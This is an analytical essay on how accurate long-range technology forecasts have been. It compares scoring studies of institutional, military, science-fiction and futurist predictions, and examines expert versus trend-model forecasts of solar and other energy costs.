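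Under the project's rule, a forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event must happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event must fall inside that range. A forecast with a wrong number can still succeed if the date is close enough. For example, one forecast from 1972 was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Because the forecast was for 28 years ahead, the allowed error was about eight years, and it would count as a success. But a forecast also fails if the event happens much too early, just as it does if the event never happens.

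By this rule, about 38% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did. Kott and Perconti (2018) quote these figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* before presenting a much higher success rate of their own.

### What "worse than a random guess" means

Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess". Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), a philosophy paper on whether people can predict the far future, quotes this as evidence that they forecast badly over long periods. Fye and colleagues were not comparing the forecasts with coin tosses, though their wording sounds that way.

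*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study that reused the project's statistical tests, explains how the random guess works. The calculation assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years, and that someone predicts its date by picking a number between 1 and 36 years at random. The 59 years are the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest timing error (23 years) in Mullins's data after she removed extreme cases. The average guess is about 18 years ahead, so the 30% rule gives it a window about 11 years wide. The chance that the event falls inside that window is roughly 11 ÷ 59, or 19%. Mullins's more exact calculation gives 21%. The figure depends on the data, so the 2013 benchmark may have been somewhat different.

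The imaginary guesser has a large advantage because the event always happens. Someone who forecasts human hibernation can be wrong because nobody ever achieves it, while the guesser can only get the date wrong. "Worse than a random guess" means that long-range forecasters did worse than someone guessing random dates for events that were certain to occur. It does not mean that people would do better to believe the opposite of what forecasters say.

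The benchmark also applies one average to every forecast, although the window widens as forecasts get longer. On the same assumptions, a random guess would succeed about 10% of the time at ten years ahead and about 25% at 25 years. This changes the meaning of one of Mullins's main findings, that success did not decline with forecast length. In her data, 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 34% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of those for more than 20 years. The ten-year forecasts succeeded more than three times as often as random guesses, but those for more than 20 years only about one and a half times as often.

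Mullins's test does not support her further conclusion that all seven forecasting methods in her study beat random guessing. It checked only whether a method was clearly worse than the 21% benchmark. Expert opinion scored 17%, which could easily be bad luck with so few forecasts, but is hardly evidence that experts did better than chance.

### The follow-up study

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study because it wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when making grants. It chose reports from organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins took forecasts for at least ten years ahead from 16 of these reports. The forecasts cover population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, but the last row includes their forecasts.

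| Method | Happened within the window | Happened at some point | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 49% | 67% | 3 |
| Judging trends without numbers | 42% | 69% | 1 |
| Models | 38% | 59% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 31% | 50% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 17% | 33% | 1 |
| All forecasts | 36% | 56% | 16 |

The gap between 36% and 56% comes from events that happened before or after the allowed window. Long-range forecasters in this collection were right more often than not about whether something would happen, and when it did happen, the date fell within the window about 64% of the time. They showed no general tendency to predict events too soon.

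Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. In the later study, experts came last on both. But all of its expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so the result may reflect that report rather than expert opinion in general.

Mullins also scored 32 dated forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 of them (38%) succeeded. This is close to Albright's figure, even though the rule and many of the forecasts differed.

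The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%, compared with 14% for long-range forecasts in the 2013 paper. The same firm used the same rule both times, so most of the difference probably comes from which documents it scored. Neither figure reliably estimates how often long-range technology forecasts come true in general.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Technology forecasting became an organised discipline after the Second World War. According to the National Research Council, the US government wanted at that time to identify technologies that would matter to the military. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored military technology forecasts from the 1990s. They took 81 statements about technology in 2020 from five authors or groups of authors. The sources included a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, a magazine article and a think-tank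 report.

Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements within their expertise, and each statement got at least four ratings. The scale ran from 0 (not true at all) through about 0.2 (somewhat true), 0.5 (half true) and about 0.8 (mostly true) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted, even if it was not in wide use, as long as somebody in any technologically developed country had built a complete system that passed its tests, offered it for sale, or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often do not buy a new weapon until they need it, and they wanted to score technical progress separately from politics.

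The ratings sometimes differed widely. When the scientists judged whether a tank or gun would operate unmanned, six gave a 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to the raters who knew the field best.

The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to promising areas of research, but this is a much weaker test, because a technology can remain promising for decades without ever working.

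As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots, so three collections show a similar pattern. However, part of the gap in the military study arose because the list of weapons included two pairs of contradictory forecasts, and at least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong. One pair said that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and that laser weapons would not be available, and the other made similar claims about electromagnetic guns.

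### Why the military forecasts scored so much higher

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating says it happened by 2000 | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Part of about 300 | Event within 30% of the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Event within 30% of the predicted date | 37% |
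| Kott and Perconti | 81 | At least half true by 2020 | 81% |

The most important difference is how the studies treat dates. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020. If engineers finished it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a complete success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their window would run from about 2013 to 2027. If it appeared in 2025, the verdicts would be reversed. Early arrivals are common when forecasters name technologies already well advanced, so Kott and Perconti's rule should usually give higher scores.

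Their rule also required only a tested system, while many of Kahn and Wiener's items were about cheap or widespread use. Kay writes that the Hudson Institute expected automated grocery stores, which he considered technically feasible in 1998 but unwanted. A demonstration of such a store would satisfy the military rule, but it would not fulfill a forecast that most people would shop that way.

Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague, combined similar ones, and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Removing qualifications makes a forecast harder to satisfy, so these changes did not all raise the score. But shortening a forecast can make it easier to satisfy. One item, from a 1996 report, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had already put a stealthy cruise missile into service in the early 1990s.

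The subject may also have helped, because armies pay for many of the weapons that military writers predict, so a forecast can help make itself come true. That makes such forecasts useful for planning research, but their record does not carry over to technologies that depend on millions of private customers.

Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range technology forecasts can be quite accurate. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that informed writers in the 1990s could name many military systems that engineers would be able to build within about 25 years. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without any of those writers predicting them, so their evidence doesn't show that the writers foresaw the most important ones.

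### Muehlhauser's obstacles

In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed this research, including the study he had commissioned from Mullins, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. He gave seven reasons, which apply to these studies to different degrees.

Vague wording is a problem, but probably not the main cause of the low scores. In Mullins's study, 41% of the forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation, but most of the documents with the lowest success rates contained none that needed a lot. The Gordon and Helmer study was an exception. It predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. Recent forecasts can be just as vague. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, grades its own annual predictions and conceded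 that 3D printing and the metaverse had fallen short in 2024. But it also predicted that generative AI would bring new applications "both beneficial and detrimental" (quoted in Graffius's *Top Predictions of 2024, Tested in 2025*), which could hardly have turned out false.

Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. Some forecasts in Mullins's collection were about the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which no longer exist. Her team could not verify about 43% of the usable forecasts, because it lacked either time or good information. The overall success rate could range from 20%, if all of these failed, to 63%, if all succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is far wider than the differences in success rate between most of the methods.

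The most serious obstacle is that almost none of the forecasts in these collections came with probabilities, so the studies measure hit rates rather than calibration. Muehlhauser's estimate for Kahn and Wiener comes closest to a calibration result, but he had to infer their confidence from a few sentences. Kott and Perconti made the problem worse by removing the uncertainty some of the forecasters they scored had expressed.

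The studies also lacked a good baseline. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used, and Albright had no baseline, nor did Kott and Perconti. Asking ordinary educated people in 1967 which of the 100 innovations they expected would have helped, but nobody seems to have done so. Kott and Perconti describe a small study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

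Muehlhauser found that even famous forecasting projects usually had no plan to check their results, and the forecasters had little to lose by being wrong. The thriller writer, for example, was presumably writing mainly to entertain. The studies may therefore underestimate what careful people can do. But better incentives might make forecasters less confident without making them much better at predicting which technologies will succeed.

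The studies also cannot show what makes forecasts accurate, since nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. In Mullins's study, forecasts made with different methods also differed in subject, date and source document. Trend extrapolation might have scored well because it works, or because people use it mostly for quantities that change smoothly, such as population.

Finally, Muehlhauser doubted that these old exercises resembled the forecasts his own organisation makes. The exercises are even less like claims about transformative technology, because most of them concern a single device or statistic. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is more relevant because it separates predictions about new technology from predictions about its effects. Fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were on their way to coming true, and technical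 expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

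## Science-fiction writers and futurists: two scorings that disagree

Studies such as Albright's and Mullins's mostly scored forecasts from research institutes and other organisations. In 2022 two people published scores for well-known individuals and reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of three science-fiction writers. They were right about 44% of the time, and he called their record "fine". The programmer Dan Luu scored futurists from a Wikipedia list, and the most accurate was right 10% of the time.

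### Karnofsky's three writers

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to such ideas by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and he warned against looking only at people famous for having been right. Karnofsky replied in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He wanted people who had thought a good deal about technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up the phrase and used the names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions from their nonfiction only.

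This choice avoids the worst selection effect, but some selection may remain. One reader suggested that science fiction ages badly when its author predicts the future poorly, so a poor forecaster might never have become one of the Big Three. Another thought that television programmes had often invited Asimov to talk about the future, which would make him more than a random clever person.

Arb spent about eight weeks on the project. It gathered books, essays and interviews covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and found predictions by searching the text and reading. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's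 dated predictions. Karnofsky's totals include only predictions for 30 or more years ahead.

The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but in line with existing trends) to 5 (no trend to go on). They assigned these ratings decades later, and hindsight can make a correct prediction look easier than it was. In the table, "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and the percentages exclude the ambiguous predictions.

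| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov and Clarke have similar overall hit rates, but the scorers considered 28 of Asimov's 66 predictions difficult and only 28 of Clarke's 325. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Scientific American also checked his 1964 predictions and attributed some of the failures to a lack of will rather than a lack of technology. For example, economic and political obstacles delayed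 large solar power stations in the desert.

Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold, and in another that people would still be looking for a cure. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke somewhere in between. He admits he had no numerical benchmark for "fine", so the verdict depends on how hard the predictions look to him. He also did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were. He thinks past forecasters often had a reasonable chance of being right about interesting questions but presented their predictions with far too much certainty. He says the same of Kahn and Wiener.

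### Disputes over single predictions

Arb offered to pay for corrections, and LessWrong readers challenged several scores. For example, Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew only eight years later. The researcher who had collected the data replied that Heinlein meant mass travel, because in the preceding passage a couple discuss an elderly aunt's life on the Moon.

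The same reader had more success disputing the score for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and a military command post. The reader thought it was wrong, and the researcher agreed to change it to ambiguous. They never agreed about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was waiting "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). The researcher took this to mean that ordinary customers could buy it, while the reader thought it meant that the technology would be ready if someone paid the large cost.

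Rescoring one prediction changes Heinlein's hit rate by less than two percentage points. Luu's study shows that the rules scorers apply to every prediction make much more difference.

### Luu's futurists

Luu wanted to know which ways of predicting the future had worked. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those with predictions he could find that were old enough to judge. None had a good record, so for comparison he added some people he remembered as accurate. He acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

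| Person | Chosen from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia list | 4 of 59 right (7%) |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Wikipedia list | 8 of 79 right (10%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia list | 3% right |
| Gerard O'Neill, Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco | Wikipedia list | None right, but few that Luu could judge |
| John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler | Wikipedia list | Mostly too vague to score |
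| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu's memory | 4.5 of 9 right (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu's memory | 23 of 23 bets won, by Caplan's own count |
| Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s | Luu's memory | Too loosely dated to score, but very accurate in outline |

Luu scored predictions as written. A prediction that joined several claims with "and" counted as correct only if all of them came true. He counted near misses as misses, and did not score statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false. He scored only the early part of one book by Kaku and one by Dixon.

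According to Luu, the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, most often exponential growth, and knew little about the details. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The accurate forecasters knew their fields well and took their own mistakes seriously. Yegge, for example, gave himself a lower score than Luu gave him.

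This explanation is plausible, and Luu notes that it largely agrees with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. But Luu's own comparison is weak evidence for it, because he picked the accurate people already considering them accurate. Yegge made only nine predictions, mostly about his own industry and the next five to ten years. Caplan usually bets against other people's extreme claims. As Luu points out, someone using that strategy will not predict a big change until it is already very likely.

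### Volunteers' scores for Kurzweil

Other people had scored Kurzweil before Luu, with very different results. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions about 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated as many as they were willing to, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told the volunteers not to mark a prediction down for being trivial and not to give an ambiguous one the benefit of the doubt.

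Armstrong found that 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, had almost the same instructions but chose which statements to rate. Their figures were 30% and 57%.

In 2020 Armstrong published 34 volunteers' ratings of 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12% "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about lifelike virtual contact between people, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images.

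Luu objected that these are shares of ratings, not of predictions. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 averages (about 3%) rounded to "true". But averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. By the same method, only 32 predictions (30%) were "false", although more than half of the ratings were. Luu also called the totals meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. Skipping matters little for the 2019 predictions, since 24 volunteers rated every statement and supplied about four fifths of the ratings. The objection is stronger for the earlier study, in which one person supplied about a third of the ratings.

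Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Muehlhauser's essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression of futurists in general, as good at judging which technologies are feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting social consequences. Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039, but later scores will probably be higher whether or not the defenders are right, because most of the predictions will stay true once they come true. Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy doesn't fit a fixed delay. In 2001 he expected the change by 2011, but by 2016, 15 years later, he had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029.

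### Where the gap comes from

Near misses explain only part of the difference between Karnofsky's figures and Luu's. If all the predictions Arb graded as ambiguous or near misses count as wrong, the three writers' combined hit rate falls from 44% to 37%. Luu accepts that this is still well above his futurists' rate.

How scorers treat compound predictions matters more for some items. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked the whole sentence wrong because only the part about books was true. Clarke predicted in 1986 that by 2019 robots would be doing several skilled jobs. Arb scored each job separately and marked four right, including crime fighting and inspecting nuclear plants, and one wrong ("cybernetic companions"). Under Luu's rule, the whole prediction would count as one miss.

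Luu disagreed with Armstrong's volunteers about one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 because they scored different versions of it. The volunteers' version said that people would use almost unbreakable encryption and that privacy would still be a major political issue. They gave it an average score of 1.4, where 1 means "true", which made it one of the two most accurate predictions in their study. Luu used the version on Wikipedia and marked it wrong because it adds that public places and workplaces are monitored everywhere and all actions are recorded permanently.

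Arb was also more generous than Luu with vague statements. Clarke wrote in 1960 that we may one day have machines that organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards", and Arb marked this as a correct prediction of 3D printing. Luu would not have scored it, because of the word "may". Read literally, it might also describe something closer to Drexler's assembler. In its notes, Arb called another of Clarke's hits, about the values we should want in AI, "almost too vague to mean anything". Luu also found that Arb had marked as correct a passage consisting only of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport.

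Arb's rules sometimes counted against the writers. Clarke predicted, without giving a date, that surgeons would operate on patients a world away. Arb assigned the prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that such operations are rare.

Luu was sometimes too strict. Dixon predicted in 1998 that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from their garages and bedrooms to tiny audiences. Luu marked this wrong because far more people did so than Dixon expected. He also lowered forecasters' hit rates by refusing to score a few correct predictions that he considered too easy, though he gave credit for others that he called boring.

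The two studies' results would probably have differed even under identical scoring rules, because the studies scored different kinds of prediction. Most of Luu's futurists expected the world to be transformed soon, while many of Clarke's predictions were modest, such as that students would send their term papers to professors by computer.

Readers can even disagree about how many predictions a text contains. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an attempt to have language models apply Arb's scoring to a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs. A more consistent model found 15 in a typical run, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of them matched, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so this is not an independent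 check on Arb. The method is promising mainly because it could make it easier to score many more writers.

Luu's attention to exact wording seems closer to the right standard for forecasts that give a date, because anyone who acted on one would have relied on its details. Arb's figures are more useful for judging whether thoughtful people can foresee roughly which technologies are coming.

### Do AI forecasts rest on better methods?

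Karnofsky thinks that forecasts about transformative AI deserve more trust than the three writers' predictions, which he believes were mostly off-the-cuff guesses. He points to surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and to reports on which Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours. The staff also state probabilities in those reports and have generally practised calibration.

Luu replied that stating probabilities helps only if the numbers come from understanding the subject, and that if a long report's result depends mainly on one figure its author guessed, the rest of the work adds little. He also accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding results up in favour of his own view. A reader on LessWrong expected serious AI reports to do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because their authors care about looking respectable. Another reader answered that the three writers had a strong incentive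 to be entertaining rather than accurate.

More effort does not reliably produce a higher hit rate. *The Year 2000* drew on five years of institute research, yet its hit rate was almost the same as Asimov's, though the scoring rules differed. Stating probabilities has a clearer advantage because other people can check them. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, found that AI experts' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But those forecasts were about narrow tasks and at most seven years ahead, so they are weak evidence about whether experts can predict a transformation of the economy.

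Karnofsky thinks his case holds without better methods. He argues that someone who cannot tell whether AI forecasts are like Asimov's difficult predictions or Heinlein's nearly worthless ones should still take the possibility of transformation seriously. Even odds between the two would imply a hit rate of about 27%, the average of Asimov's 48% and Heinlein's 6%. But a hit rate for predictions about phones and Mars landings is not the probability that AI will transform the economy, which is a much larger claim. A probability well below 27% would still be a good reason to prepare, but mainly because the change would be so large, rather than because of these writers' records.

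## Solar power costs: expert judgement against trend models

Forecasts of solar power costs are easier to score than Asimov's or Kurzweil's predictions because they give a number and a date, and many also give a range of likely outcomes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Most energy models and surveyed experts underestimated how fast costs would fall in the 2010s. Simple extrapolations of the past trend were more accurate.

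### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the formula:

cost = a × Xᵇ

Here a is the cost of the first unit, X is cumulative production and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, and engineers call the fractional drop, 1 − 2ᵇ, the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32, and three doublings bring the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of the original. Each doubling takes twice as many new units as the one before.

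Gordon Moore of the chip company Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name "Moore's law" for a general rule that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed share, r, each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × (1 − r)ᵗ

At 10% a year, the cost halves in a little under seven years.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that solar energy production had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. With a learning rate of 20%, that growth implies that costs fall by about 11% a year. If production later took six years to double, Wright's law would imply a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's law would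 still give 11%.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The paper also forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the actual average for new large plants was 5.7 cents. The paper's forecast for 2030 is 2 cents, but its range of 0.4 to 11 cents is so wide that almost any plausible price would fall inside it.

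According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws nearly always miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. The cost records are therefore weak evidence on whether making more panels lowers the price. If it does, early subsidies made later panels cheaper, but if progress simply comes with time, governments could have waited. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still call the choice between the two laws an open question.

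### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how reliable forecasts from Moore's law are. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database of whatever cost records researchers at the Santa Fe Institute could find. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals and metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium. The rest included transistors, Japanese beer, black-and-white televisions and solar panels.

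Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount that differs each year. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a silicon shortage raises the price of panels, someone who draws a trend line through the whole record will expect the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the new, higher price and expect the usual yearly fall from there.

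They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting past values using only the data from before them. They took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, calculated the average yearly change, and used it to forecast each later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the starting point forward a year each time, and produced 6,391 forecasts.

The model also implies how quickly errors should grow. If h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the average squared error (on the logarithmic scale) should be proportional to

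h + h²/m

The h term reflects the new shocks that arrive each year and add up. The h²/m term arises because the forecaster can only estimate the drift, and a small error in the yearly change becomes a large one after many years. With m = 5, the expression equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The size of the error grows with the square root of these figures, so a ten-year forecast should typically miss by five times as much as a one-year forecast, and a twenty-year forecast by nine times as much. More data shrinks the second term, so with m = 33 the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to 32.

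The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version implies, because years of unusually fast progress tend to cluster, as do slow ones. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter to allow for this and chose the value that best matched the errors. The adjusted formula fitted well at nearly every horizon. They chose the parameter using the same forecasts, so the test is not completely independent, but a single parameter could not have produced a good fit at 20 different horizons if the errors had grown in a very different way. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the model predicted.

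### Checking the forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 onwards, using 33 yearly changes and an average fall of about 10% a year. The table shows their adjusted formula's forecasts in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

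Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, so the middle forecast was about 30% too high. A forecast that the price would stay at $0.82 would have been three and a half times the actual figure.

The outcome was also well inside the range, but the upper limit was 17 times the lower one, so this is weak evidence that the range was right. The upper limit hardly changes between 2018 and 2030, because the growing uncertainty offsets the expected progress. Farmer and Lafond accordingly estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

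### Surveys of experts

The usual alternative is an expert elicitation, a structured survey in which researchers ask specialists for a best estimate and a range. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such surveys with four models that used Wright's law or Moore's law, across six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two types of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen. All the forecasts were for 2019 and were made no more than ten years earlier.

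Each forecast gave a range meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. For five of the six technologies, the models' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost. But both experts and models tended to overestimate costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, reports that costs ended up below the middle forecasts for five of the six technologies.

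That bias may not be general. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six would be too high about 11% of the time. The same decade of climate policy also supported all six technologies, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

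The evidence that experts are overconfident is stronger because it comes from more than this study. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews also found actual values outside experts' ranges too often. In 2015, for example, researchers asked wind power specialists for a low estimate that future costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. Actual costs had fallen below it by 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). The 140 specialists surveyed in 2020 gave forecasts about half as high as the old ones.

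A model that extended the long-run trend would have missed much of that fall too. Berkeley Lab estimates that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35 to 46% over those five years, two to four times the historical rate. It suggests competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates as possible reasons. Interest rates can rise again, and they don't depend on the number of turbines built.

Experts may also hold back forecasts that sound extreme. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar power costs had already fallen that fast.

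Experts seem to do better when asked about the technology rather than its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then look up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. For three technologies with known histories, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. A stronger test would be to forecast a technology's costs before they are known.

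Direct forecasts of battery prices can be badly wrong. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks pointed to a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years earlier. Truck batteries may cost more than the average pack, so the comparison could exaggerate the error, but the gap is still very large. The same paper finds a learning rate of 28%, at which four more doublings of production would lower the price to about $27.

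### Energy models and the official record

Many climate policy studies use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system to find affordable ways of meeting a climate target. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections in which nine teams estimated how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
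|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Every projection | Less than 6% | Less than 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Projections from the same team share most of their assumptions, so the 2,905 projections are closer to nine independent failures. Way and colleagues found that projected costs were too high even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation. This weakens the defence that a projection is not a forecast because it shows only what would happen under a given policy.

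The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many used it. They also added limits on how quickly the world could build solar plants, and floors below which costs could not fall. In a model, cheaper panels lead to more construction, which makes panels cheaper still, and without limits the modelled construction may be faster than any real economy could achieve. The limits were much too tight, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* adds that some modellers relied on old data or left out learning curves entirely. Many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

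The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has a similar record. *Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the IEA's scenarios consistently underestimated the growth of solar capacity, and Way and colleagues found that its cost projections were too high. They also point to a forecast of 2020 solar costs that researchers published in 2010 using a simple version of Wright's law. It was far more accurate than any projection the IEA or the integrated assessment teams made at the time.

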